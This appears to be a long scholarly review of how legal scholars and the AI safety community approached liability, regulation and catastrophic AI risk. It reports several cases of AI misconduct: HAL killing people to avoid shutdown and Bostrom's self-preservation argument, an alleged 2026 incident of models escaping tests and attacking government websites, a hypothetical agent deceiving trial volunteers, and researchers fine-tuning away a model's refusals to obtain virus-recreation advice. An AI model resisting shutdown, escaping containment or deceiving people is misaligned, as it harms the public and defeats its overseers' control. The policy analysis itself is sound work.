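Scherer did not want to give the agency he proposed the power to ban unsafe AI, because he feared that this would stifle innovation. He later conceded that a catastrophic risk might require FDA-style approval, but he left open whether to require it. He expects people to decide according to how dangerous they think AI is. Those who agree with Musk will want strict oversight, while those who think the risks are manageable will probably oppose any interference with development.

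The scheme is therefore a compromise between people who disagree about the facts, and it is hard to say when it would be the right choice. It is too weak if the catastrophic risk is real, and if the risk isn't real and AI improves slowly, Scherer thinks ordinary tort law may be adequate. The strongest argument for the scheme is that AI could improve quickly without threatening everyone, and judges would then fall behind while a voluntary system might keep up. Scherer also cites Bostrom for the possibility of such rapid improvement.

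### Vladeck's HAL and Tutt's use of Yudkowsky

Vladeck begins with HAL, which kills people who are planning to switch it off. This is a more dramatic loss of control than any example in Scherer's article. Bostrom described a similar danger in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

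Vladeck cites this article but misdescribes it. He writes that there is "already emerging evidence" that intelligent machines can learn to break rules to preserve their own existence, citing Bostrom and some news reports. Bostrom's article is a philosophical argument and contains no report of a machine doing so. Elsewhere Vladeck quotes Bostrom's suggestion that machines able to make their own plans may be more like persons. That bears on Vladeck's real subject, which is whether a machine can be somebody's agent. In a footnote, he mentions the idea that machines will one day exceed human intelligence and adds that the first autonomous machines probably will not.

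Vladeck uses "HAL problem" to mean an injury that nobody can trace to a human mistake. HAL's own conduct is easy to explain, though. The definition better fits the driverless car that brakes too gently for no clear reason, but that car isn't resisting anyone. Vladeck designed his rule for the car. It might also help the astronauts' families, who could collect from HAL's makers without proving a defect. It would make HAL easier to switch off only to the extent that the prospect of paying made its designers more careful.

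The disaster HAL causes is also small by the standards of the safety literature. Vladeck can discuss a legal claim over it only because people are left alive to bring one.

Tutt found Yudkowsky more useful. The chapter Tutt cites, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, warns that AI could threaten human survival, but he mainly uses it for the idea that machines may think in unfamiliar ways. Besides the point about human evolution, he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that two AI designs might be less alike than "you are to a petunia".

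Tutt gives self-improving AI one paragraph. He writes that many futurists, looking 20 to 40 years ahead, fear an algorithm that could design better learning algorithms than itself and soon pass beyond human understanding. One of his footnotes cites the wiki of LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, for the competing meanings of "singularity". Tutt then says such an algorithm is probably a long way off and turns to "the more immediate future".

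Tutt's next example is closer to the safety literature than he indicates. Someone tells a robot to darken a room, and it smashes the light bulbs. Like the textbook's machine for ending suffering, the robot does what someone said rather than what they meant. Tutt presents this as a problem of prediction, which a regulator could reduce by testing the robot before sale. Testing works well for this robot because its mistake costs a few dollars and the engineers can try again, but it would be much less useful if the first serious mistake left no chance to correct it.

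Tutt puts self-improving algorithms at the top of his scale of complexity but doesn't suggest special rules for them. They would presumably need approval before sale, but that wouldn't prevent any harm they did inside the company that built them.

### Calo's case against the "AI apocalypse"

Calo wrote his 2017 essay as a guide to AI policy for newcomers. He covers discrimination, the use of force, safety, privacy and jobs, and then the fear that AI threatens human survival. He calls this fear "oddly tenacious", but he thinks he has to answer it because his other subjects would hardly matter if it were justified.

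Calo first notes that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom, who warned about losing control of AI, had never worked in the field. He reports a complaint by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that this was typical of people who gave such warnings. Calo then argues that researchers had no known way to build a machine that could match people at everything. A program could beat anyone at chess, but nothing in the research literature suggested how to fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence. The Australian computer scientist Mary-Anne Williams had told him that after six decades of work, robots were about as smart as insects.

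Calo considers three ways AI might end humanity. In the first, it becomes conscious and kills everyone out of hatred or to make room for itself. He finds almost no support for this in computer science and cites Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who said that computers have no testosterone.

In the second scenario, AI kills everyone by accident. Somebody tells a very powerful machine to make paperclips, and it destroys the Earth while mining for metal. Calo admits that this story "has its attractions", since computers do what people tell them and not what people want. But the machine would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit everyone alive, which he thinks is about as unlikely as a machine that hates us.

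Calo worries more about the third possibility, that people use AI to attack society. They might break into nuclear systems, crash a market, or incite violence with targeted lies. Even so, he sees few ways such an attack could end humanity.

Calo also makes a joke about Bostrom, who wrote in 2003 about the possibility that we live in a computer simulation created by our descendants. If AI is going to kill everyone, Calo reasons, there will be no descendants to create the simulation, so Bostrom must be wrong about something. But Bostrom's paper concludes only that at least one of three things is true, and one of them, that civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can run such simulations, is consistent with worrying about AI.

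Calo's main objection is that policymakers who prepare for a machine uprising have less time for programs that already influence criminal sentences and hiring, and that funders may neglect research on the harm AI does now. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the trouble with computers was that they were too stupid and had already taken over the world. Solon Barocas, who studies the social effects of computing, feared an "AI Policy Winter", by analogy with the collapse of research funding in the late 1980s.

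### The Stanford and White House reports

Two reports from 2016 took a similar view of the danger. One came from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose panel included Calo. The panel looked at how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 and found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and the panel didn't expect anyone to do so in the near future.

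A month later the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report agreed with most experts in industry that AI as capable as a person in every area was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

The White House nevertheless gave long-term safety more attention than Calo later did. It thought the best preparation was to address the security and safety problems of existing systems while also funding research on more capable ones. It also wanted companies to keep the government informed about their progress, including any sign that an important milestone was near. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain forecast, because it gave officials some chance of noticing if they were wrong.

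### Replies to Calo

Calo undermines his own argument about outsiders. In a footnote he names Russell as one of a "handful" of AI experts who shared Musk's concern, and he says he had heard established computer scientists describe versions of the doomsday scenario at several events. The example of a machine that ends suffering by killing everyone comes from a textbook that many of the people he relied on had studied. Its co-author, Norvig, was a research director at Google.

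A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, also from 2017, suggests that more than a handful of people shared the concern. They asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers of 352 researchers gave an even chance of this within 45 years. The median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, at 5%. These figures show that people in the field took the danger seriously, but not that it was real, because experts in building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it.

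The objection to the paperclip machine depends on what makes a machine "primitive". Calo assumes that a machine able to outwit everyone would also have abandoned a silly goal. Bostrom would reply that ability and goals are separate. A chess program doesn't stop trying to win at chess as it gets stronger. Calo could still reasonably doubt that engineers would ever give a powerful system such a crude goal. But the textbook example ends the same way, even though its goal, reducing suffering, is one that many kind people would choose.

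The Future of Life Institute compared spending on safety research to buying home insurance. If a $400,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $400, yet many owners would gladly pay a $500 premium. The institute argued that a modest amount of research is likewise justified even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is low, as long as it is more than negligible.

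By the same reasoning, if $10 million of research reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. That is $1,250 per life, a cost that few public safety programmes match.

But nobody could know in 2017 that $10 million would have that effect. Research may fail, whereas an insurer is bound by contract to pay for the house. At $1,250 a life, there is also no obvious reason to stop at a modest amount. Anyone who imagines a terrible enough disaster could use the same calculation to demand money for preventing it, so it is necessary to judge first which disasters are plausible.

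Calo accepts part of the insurance argument. He writes that if there is any risk to humanity, "some thought and debate is worthwhile", but he objects to disproportionate attention. So he and the institute mostly disagree about how much attention is too much. He gives no figures for what long-term safety was receiving or what other research had lost to it, so it is difficult to tell whether he was right.

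### Later evidence

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed it. People could no longer say that the warnings came from outside the field, although LeCun still rejected them.

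Calo didn't change his mind. In posts on Twitter he suggested that executives had two reasons to talk about extinction. Such talk drew attention to a far-fetched danger that would cost them little to address, unlike the effects of AI on workers, privacy and the environment, and it made their products sound very powerful. He thought that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by worsening existing problems such as inequality and unreliable information. In 2017 he had complained that the people raising the alarm knew too little about AI, but his complaint now was that they had too much to gain from raising it. Ignorance and self-interest may be reasons to distrust a speaker, but they don't show that the speaker is wrong.

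His claim that there was no path to general ability has proved wrong. In June 2017, a few months before his essay came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove difficult theorems and answer medical questions, and models could work for long periods as agents. Researchers achieved this without first modeling a lower mammal. Tutt's guess that self-improvement was a long way off also looks doubtful, now that AI companies use their models to help build the next ones.

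Scherer's distinction between local and general control makes the incidents of 2026 easier to interpret. If, as the November lawsuit alleges, models escaped from tests and attacked government websites, the companies lost local control of their systems. Nobody has lost general control, because people could still shut the models down. These cases also weaken LeCun's point about testosterone, since a program can break out of a test to complete an ordinary task, without any desire to dominate.

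Neither the new abilities nor the incidents show that a more capable system would escape everyone's control, or that the result would be catastrophic. Engineers may learn from small failures, as they did with aircraft, or a more capable system may hide its failures better. A long run of harmless incidents would be consistent with either possibility.

An attack on a government website is a present harm, so a regulator that studies such attacks doesn't face the choice between present and future dangers that Calo feared. The White House expected this kind of overlap in 2016. But there is much less overlap between an AI that escapes from a test and one that unfairly rejects a job applicant. The small federal centre that tests AI models concentrates on national security, which leaves it little capacity for the harms that Calo put first.

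## What the safety community took from legal scholars, 2015 to 2020

Two years before Calo dismissed the fear of an AI catastrophe, he commented on a document that set research priorities for people who had that fear. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI in early 2015 and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and useful, which more than 8,000 people signed. The document behind the letter became *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Tegmark, a physicist, was FLI's president.

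### Law as a short-term problem

Russell and colleagues divide research priorities into short-term and long-term, and propose legal research only among the short-term ones. A single section on law and ethics covers liability for driverless cars, the ethical choices such cars must make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the duties of computer scientists.

In their item on driverless cars, Russell and colleagues write that if these cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, carmakers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They cite Vladeck when they ask which legal framework would best secure the cars' safety benefits, and Calo's paper on cyberlaw when they ask whether cyberlaw can handle AI or whether AI needs separate treatment. They also mention Calo's robotics commission as one way for governments to get expert advice.

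These are passing citations. The document leaves out Vladeck's answer, that the companies behind a car should share the cost of unexplained crashes. Its joke about lawsuits treats liability as a threat to safer cars, whereas Vladeck thought predictable strict liability might encourage innovation. Calo had argued that robots would raise different legal problems from the Internet, and the document presents his conclusion as a question. This treatment is reasonable in a list of research topics meant to send readers to the literature.

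The section ends with six criteria for judging a policy: whether anyone can verify compliance, whether governments can enforce it, how far it reduces risk, whether it avoids stifling useful technology, whether governments would adopt it, and whether it can adapt. Russell and colleagues do not apply the criteria to any proposal, including Calo's. Scherer's certification scheme would do well on adaptability, because his agency could rewrite its testing rules quickly, but badly on verification, because the agency could not easily tell whether somebody was building an uncertified system in secret.

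The long-term part considers AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Its four headings are technical: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is what people want, keeping the system secure, and keeping people in control of it. Law appears only as an example of what engineers could not write into a utility function, the formula a machine uses to rate outcomes. Writing out a whole body of law literally would be far beyond existing techniques, and the result would work badly because legislators rely on people to apply their words sensibly. A judge who reads a ban on vehicles in a park will probably excuse an ambulance, but a machine that has only the words may not.

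This is a good observation about law, but it treats law as something for a machine to learn rather than a way to govern the people who build the machine. Under "control", for instance, Russell and colleagues ask how to design a system that will not resist being switched off, but not who should have the legal power to switch it off or who would be liable if nobody could. They present the long-term research as an addition to the short-term research, so they were not dismissing law. But a lawyer who wanted to work on catastrophic risk would have found no legal question in the long-term half of the document.

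### Scherer and the Future of Life Institute

Scherer had more contact with safety researchers than the other legal scholars did. In the first footnote of his article, he thanks Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, for advice and comments on drafts. Dewey therefore contributed to both the research priorities and the most detailed legal proposal of the period. The priorities do not mention Scherer's article, probably because he first posted a draft at the end of May 2015.

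At first, the safety community influenced Scherer, a lawyer, more than he influenced it. Ariel Conn reports in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (2016) that public warnings by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak led him to start studying AI law. Writing for FLI's website, she called his article "a highly recommended read" before the journal had printed it.

In June 2016 FLI republished Scherer's post *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016), which suggested that courts might compare an AI system to a corporation, an animal, an employee, a child or a prisoner. The animal comparison gives the clearest rule. A farmer who keeps a wolf is strictly liable if it escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens, even if it had always been tame, but the owner of a chihuahua is generally liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. Courts could likewise apply strict liability to risky systems, such as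 autonomous weapons, and a milder rule to systems with a good safety record.

Asaro had already pointed out in his FLI-funded paper that an owner may not know how far a system can change itself once it is running, which makes it hard to say whether an AI is domesticated and will stay that way. A good safety record would not prove that a system will never escape control. Scherer noted a similar problem with his own comparison to prisoners. A court could order people to confine or destroy a dangerous system, but they might be unable to obey if it ran on computers in several countries.

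Scherer also spoke at FLI's Beneficial AI conference in January 2017. In his slides, *Public Risk Management for A.I* (Scherer, 2017), he sorted the tools for managing industrial risks by whether they are formal and whether they work before or after harm occurs. The formal tools are legislation, agency rules and subsidies, which work beforehand, and court cases, which come afterwards. The informal tools are industry standards, which come before harm, and consumer choice, which responds to it. He found faults in all of them. He left out his certification scheme and gave the most space to industry standards.

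Scherer thought such standards usually fail because the industry decides how much risk the public must bear and a company can escape the rules by leaving or never joining. He thought AI might be an exception because leading companies were cooperating before any disaster had happened and AI researchers had welcomed advice from lawyers and ethicists. If the industry reached a real consensus and wrote it down, courts could also give the standards legal force by treating them as part of the duty of care.

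Suppose an agreement includes a written standard requiring delivery robots to stop when they lose contact with their operator. A firm that never joined the agreement ignores the standard, and its robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian can still use the standard as evidence that the firm was careless. This was probably Scherer's most practical idea for the safety community, because researchers could shape the law by writing good technical standards, without waiting for Congress. But it shares the usual limits of tort law, including its weak influence on firms that cannot pay damages.

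On his last slide, he told the audience, "Don't fear law, policy, and ethics people", and urged them not to stop at general statements of principle. Two months later, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Scherer called AI law "largely a blank slate". He thought transparency might be the best guarantee of safety available, but doubted it would be enough. If machines routinely make the important decisions in medicine, law and finance 50 years from now, people may understand how each system works and still have little control over the result. This loss of control is more gradual than the one in his article, and harder for a court to deal with, because there may be no accident to sue over.

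*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, 2017), an op-ed from that July by FLI's president and two colleagues, drew attention to a neglected part of Musk's call for a regulatory agency, his proposal that it begin by learning what AI developers were doing. They wanted to educate officials before arguing about whether rules were good or bad. Calo had made much the same case for his robotics commission. The op-ed names no legal scholar, although Tegmark had cited Calo's proposal in 2015 and Conn had interviewed Scherer in March. Op-eds have little room for references, so the omission does not prove that the three had learned nothing from the lawyers, but unfamiliarity can't explain it.

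### The 2015 grants

FLI also paid for some work on law and policy. Musk gave it $10 million for research after the open letter, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams applied. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million for 37 researchers. The list in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes these grants:

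| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre, shared with Cambridge, on AI strategy and policy |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Workshops to bring together experts on controlling autonomous machines |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | $116,974 | A study of liability for autonomous systems |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | $69,000 | A one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs |

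Heather Roff, whom Russell and colleagues also thank for comments, won a grant to study how people could keep meaningful control of AI-driven weapons. Another recipient, Seth Baum, planned to estimate how much various actions would reduce the danger from superintelligent AI, including laws requiring its developers to build in safety measures.

Asaro's grant was the closest to Vladeck's and Scherer's subject, and it was less than 2% of the money. He did share the safety community's worry. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* quotes him as saying that AIs would be "largely indifferent to us" but could still do great harm if people designed them badly.

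Asaro explains why such machines would cause problems for the law. Human control has worked as a "kill switch", because someone can stop a machine before it does too much damage. Human responsibility has worked as a "policy lever", because governments can influence what a machine does by punishing or rewarding the person who uses it. An autonomous system weakens both. Asaro connects liability with loss of control more directly than Vladeck does. If nobody is responsible for a machine, the government has no one to put pressure on, even if someone can still stop it.

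Asaro does not develop the idea into a rule for very capable AI, and he does not cite Vladeck, Calo or Scherer. His legal sources include a book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White on the law of artificial agents and two papers on treating robots as animals. So the grant added to the legal literature without bringing the main American proposals to the safety community.

According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (2016), the project had produced that paper and nine talks and workshops by September 2016. Asaro had also promised a book. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 page *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents* still describes the book as something the project will deliver, but the page mostly repeats the original application, so it is weak evidence that he never finished the book.

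### Governance papers and ARCHES

From 2016, some safety researchers wrote about government and politics themselves. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) ask what would be unusual about making policy for machines far more intelligent than people, and which considerations should therefore carry extra weight. One reader stresses in a summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, that the paper is not a policy proposal. Scherer, by contrast, had designed an agency in detail and left others to decide how dangerous AI was.

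Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, looked mainly at relations between countries. In a 2017 talk, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", including how AI might destabilise international politics. The following year he wrote a research agenda on AI governance for the Future of Humanity Institute. In it he thanks more than 30 people for comments, conversations and related work, including Dewey and Muehlhauser, who had both read Scherer's drafts. The list does not include Scherer, Calo, Tutt or Vladeck.

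In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the computer scientists Critch and Krueger returned to the 2015 priorities. They looked for technical research that could help prevent human extinction and sorted it by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. The cases range from the simplest, in which one person gives a task to one system, to the hardest, in which many people with different aims rely on many systems that affect each other.

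In a review of earlier agendas, Critch and Krueger give the 2015 section on law and ethics one sentence, writing that it "can be viewed as addressing multistakeholder delegation problems", which arise when a machine has to serve several people at once. Elsewhere they give the example of two driverless cars meeting. Each car must protect its own passenger well enough to keep the customer, but also respect the people in the other car. Geistfeld had reached a similar problem from the legal side when he argued that a manufacturer should be liable if it protects its buyers at the expense of bystanders.

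This reinterpretation suits some legal questions better than others. It helps decide how much risk a car may impose on a pedestrian to protect its passenger, but not who owes $500,000 to the woman on the crossing, who did not ask the car to do anything. Liability law still has to settle who owes her that money after the engineers have finished their work.

Critch and Krueger suggest research on which AI developers need outside oversight. A developer with enough data, communications capacity or processing power to build a dangerous system would have to register and accept audits. They take the idea from American farm regulation, where some rules apply only above a certain amount of production, land or stored fuel. They warn that companies could avoid oversight by staying just below the threshold, as drivers keep just under the speed limit. For example, if a dangerous system needs 1,000 chips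 and oversight starts at 1,000, a company could buy 999. They recommend setting the threshold with such behaviour in mind.

Tutt had also wanted a regulator to sort AI systems and concentrate on the most dangerous, and Scherer had mentioned limits on computing power in his testing rules. The resemblance doesn't show that either of them influenced Critch and Krueger, who explain their proposal by analogy with farms and with American guidelines for genetic research. Their bibliography lists nothing by Calo, Balkin or Scherer. It does include an article on driverless cars and the law by Contissa and colleagues, but they cite it only in passing and don't use an argument from it.

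### Why the safety community used so little

The legal scholars' focus on driverless cars and American law is at most a partial explanation. Russell and colleagues filed Vladeck under driverless cars, and a rule about who pays for a crash in Ohio would not have helped Dafoe with rivalry between governments. But Scherer wrote about AI in general and explained how people might lose control of it. Safety researchers knew his article and recommended it, so its subject can hardly be why they did not build on it.

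There is stronger evidence that the safety community gave priority to technical work. Law is not included in MIRI's agenda, the long-term research that Russell and colleagues proposed, or "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read 2016 list of research problems. When Open Philanthropy reviewed FLI's grants about a year and a half after the projects began, it judged that it would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects directly, but might have funded at least nine of the others. Its reviewers had looked at the policy projects only briefly and had little confidence in their judgment of them. That judgment may have reflected the quality of the projects rather than their subject.

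GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an earlier account of Open Philanthropy's thinking, lists law among the subjects a donor could support. FLI also funded non-technical work, giving $1.5 million to Bostrom's centre. Most of the money for such work went to strategy, and little went to the details of liability and regulation.

IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, which discusses Scherer's article, suggests that some leading AI thinkers and developers were libertarians who distrusted government. That may be true of individuals, but it doesn't match the safety community's public statements well. Musk asked for a regulator, and the FLI op-ed took his request seriously.

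There were also few lawyers in the safety community, though nobody seems to have counted them. Asaro, who received the grant for work on liability, is a philosopher. The 18 people Critch thanks for long conversations about existential risk from AI are mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers. The shortage would explain why researchers cited legal articles without using them, because it takes legal training to turn a rule for car crashes into one for systems that could escape control. Scherer wrote in 2016 of the "still-small world" of people interested in AI law, so there weren't many lawyers to recruit. Cullen O'Keefe, whom Dafoe thanks in his 2018 agenda, was then a law student. From 2020, lawyers began founding their own institutes to work on these risks.

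## Legal work on catastrophic AI risk since 2020 and its debt to the earlier articles

Researchers connected with Harvard founded one of the first of these institutes, the Legal Priorities Project, in 2020. O'Keefe helped write the project's 2021 research agenda. The agenda's purpose is to identify the legal research that would do the most good, both for people alive today and for people who will live centuries from now. Its main subjects include AI, synthetic biology and the design of political institutions.

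In 2015, Russell and colleagues listed law only among the short-term questions. By 2021, lawyers who worried about losing control of AI had a list of long-term questions to start from and an organisation that might fund research on them.

The project's working papers include Michael Livermore's "Catastrophic Risk Review" (2022), which considers why governments neglect very large risks. Kolt, whose article appears below, quotes some of his reasons. Catastrophes often cut across several fields, so no agency is clearly responsible for them. Elected officials have little reason to think far ahead, and people reason badly about unlikely events. Calo and Tutt had already complained that responsibility for robots and algorithms was scattered among agencies.

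By 2024 the project had become the Institute for Law and AI. In his article "Existential Advocacy", John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, draws on interviews to study the lawyers in this new field. Interviews can show why the lawyers took up the work, but not whether it has made AI safer.

### Weil on damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law Center in New York, also studied liability, as Vladeck had, but focused on catastrophes. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) introduces him as mainly a scholar of climate law. Filan first asks what tort law is, because he expects most of his listeners not to know.

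Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, names two faults in current American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation.

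Weil would deal with the first fault through strict liability, which the law already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities. These are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the development of frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Vladeck could not make this comparison for driverless cars. The comparison fits the training of frontier models quite well, since few companies do it, but fits their use less well because more than a billion people now use AI.

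Punitive damages are the more original part of the proposal. In one of Weil's examples, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and the drug makes them ill. The company was evidently willing to use a system whose goals it did not fully control, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse.

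Suppose the injuries come to $10 million, and that when the company started the trial there was a 1-in-100 chance of such an accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $100 million, but the company could never have paid for it. Under ordinary damages, the company would expect to pay only $100,000 (1% of $10 million), so it would refuse to spend $20 million on a precaution that removed both dangers.

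Weil wants the smaller accident to carry the price of the larger one. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*punitive damages = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of the smaller accident*

Here that is $100 million divided by 1/100, or $10 billion. The company has a 1-in-100 chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million, and it has good reason to buy the $20 million precaution.

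The calculation has a precedent in the economics of law. In 1998 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if a company escapes liability for three out of every four injuries it causes, a court that does hold it liable should make it pay four times the harm in that case. Their multiplier accounts for injuries that happened but went unpunished, whereas Weil's accounts for a disaster that never happened.

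A $10 billion award would be a thousand times the victims' losses. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the losses would be $90 million, and the company would expect to pay $900,000, less than 1% of the risk it had created. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened, which would help Weil, but no court has applied that idea on a similar scale.

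The probabilities are an even bigger difficulty. The award should be $100 billion if the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, but $1 billion if it was 1 in 10 million. Experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100, and a jury would have to choose between them.

A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, it could stop the system from contacting volunteers, leaving it just as likely to deceive people in its next job. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This limit is sensible, but it requires the jury to decide another technical question. The scheme also does little about a system that behaves well until it is capable of causing a catastrophe, because there would be no smaller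 accident to sue over.

Companies must also be able to pay. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice of a talk by Weil, adds a liability insurance requirement that rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This partly addresses the judgment-proof problem that weakens Scherer's scheme. An insurer would have to cover a possible $10 billion award, which is hard but imaginable, rather than the $100 trillion catastrophe.

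Scherer proposed reducing liability for careful companies, while Weil would increase it for all companies. Under Scherer's rules, the company in the example could have had its system certified, and the injured volunteers would then have had to prove negligence. Under Weil's rules, the volunteers would not have to prove negligence, and the company would also owe the $10 billion.

Other lawyers and policy researchers give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until the government passes proper regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, because it makes developers pay for the risks they take with other people's lives and property. This is a good reason to want liability, but making it the centrepiece means relying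 on juries to price a catastrophe, when an agency could at least require tests.

### Kolt on rare and very large harms

Noam Kolt wrote *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) while he was a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who used it for an event that is hard to predict, has extreme effects and seems easy to explain afterwards.

Kolt uses AI tools that write software to explain why developers have little reason to prevent such events. Suppose one of these tools adds a security flaw to a widely used program, and thieves use the flaw to rob millions of people. The victims, who never used the tool, would find it hard to blame its maker, because the engineers who did use it should have checked the code. Each victim may have lost too little to sue, unlike the woman on the crossing, who had $500,000 at stake. Yet their total losses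 may be more than the maker or its insurer can pay.

Kolt offers five principles for regulators. He argues that regulators should try to anticipate large harms, combine different kinds of rules, choose rules that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new rules, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The principles are much less specific than Scherer's or Tutt's designs, and Kolt calls them a roadmap, not a complete framework.

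Kolt's second principle leads him to want regulators to act on chip suppliers, developers and users, and to want more than one regulator. If one safeguard misses a dangerous system 10% of the time, three independent safeguards will all miss it only once in a thousand times. But if all three rely on the same test results from the company, they may fail together, and the chance that all three miss it could be as high as 10%. His argument counts against the single agency that both Scherer and Tutt preferred. He praises the idea of competing private regulators, which Hadfield and Clark developed.

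Kolt also wants regulators to run experiments. They could offer randomly chosen groups different rewards for finding dangerous faults in AI systems and see which rewards produce the most useful reports. They could then hide faults in some systems to check whether anyone finds them. Scherer and Tutt expected the agencies they proposed to learn over time, but neither described such a direct way of measuring whether a rule works.

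The fifth principle is the most debatable. Suppose that, without a licensing rule, a new kind of AI will probably bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause $10 trillion in harm. With the rule, the likely benefit is $60 billion and the worst harm is $1 trillion. On average, the country does better without the rule if the chance of the worst outcome is 1 in 1,000, but better with it if the chance is 1 in 100. When nobody knows which figure is right, the *maximin* approach, which Kolt takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means adopting the rule.

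Maximin faces the same objection as the insurance argument for safety research, since an imagined disaster can justify almost any restriction. Kolt partly avoids this problem by rejecting the strict precautionary principle of safety at all costs. He points out that restrictions can also do harm, for example by slowing research that would make AI safer.

### Arbel, Tokson and Lin on regulating the technology itself

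Arbel and colleagues open with an experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta language model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and it gave them step-by-step advice on recreating the virus.

A law against using AI to make weapons would not have prevented this, because the model already had the dangerous ability when Meta released it. This is the article's main reason for regulating AI as a technology instead of regulating each use separately, which a representative of IBM had urged Congress to do in 2023. A general-purpose model has too many uses for separate laws to cover, and once people have copies of it, the government can't easily control what they do with them.

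Arbel and colleagues want rules for every stage from design to release. Companies might need a licence before developing a new system, and another before using one for a new purpose. A licence to develop would cover models that a company uses only internally, which Tutt's proposed approval before sale would not.

An example from Arbel and colleagues shows why training itself might need oversight. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on people's ratings when a programming error reversed the scores. The model learned to produce the text people had rated worst, which was sexually explicit, and nobody noticed until the training had finished because the researchers were asleep. The harm was trivial, but Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an error as a major accident. A licence might not have prevented the mistake, but the researchers could have caught it sooner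 under a rule requiring someone to monitor training runs.

Arbel and colleagues also reject Calo's view that talk of extinction distracts policymakers from present harms. They call this a false choice, because an agency set up to check for discrimination could later check for more dangerous faults, and people worried about either problem could support the same law. The argument is persuasive for shared tools such as licences and audits, but less so for budgets, since a small agency still has to decide which experts to hire first.

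They also go further than Kolt on precaution. They think preventing extinction could justify giving up even enormous benefits, partly because later generations could still choose to speed up. This assumes that delay itself does little harm, but it could harm people waiting for a new medicine.

### AI agents and the law, 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent work is about AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), O'Keefe and three co-authors, including Ramakrishnan, argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that loyally break the law for their users. If a courier company told such an agent to speed up deliveries, the agent might hack a competitor's booking system.

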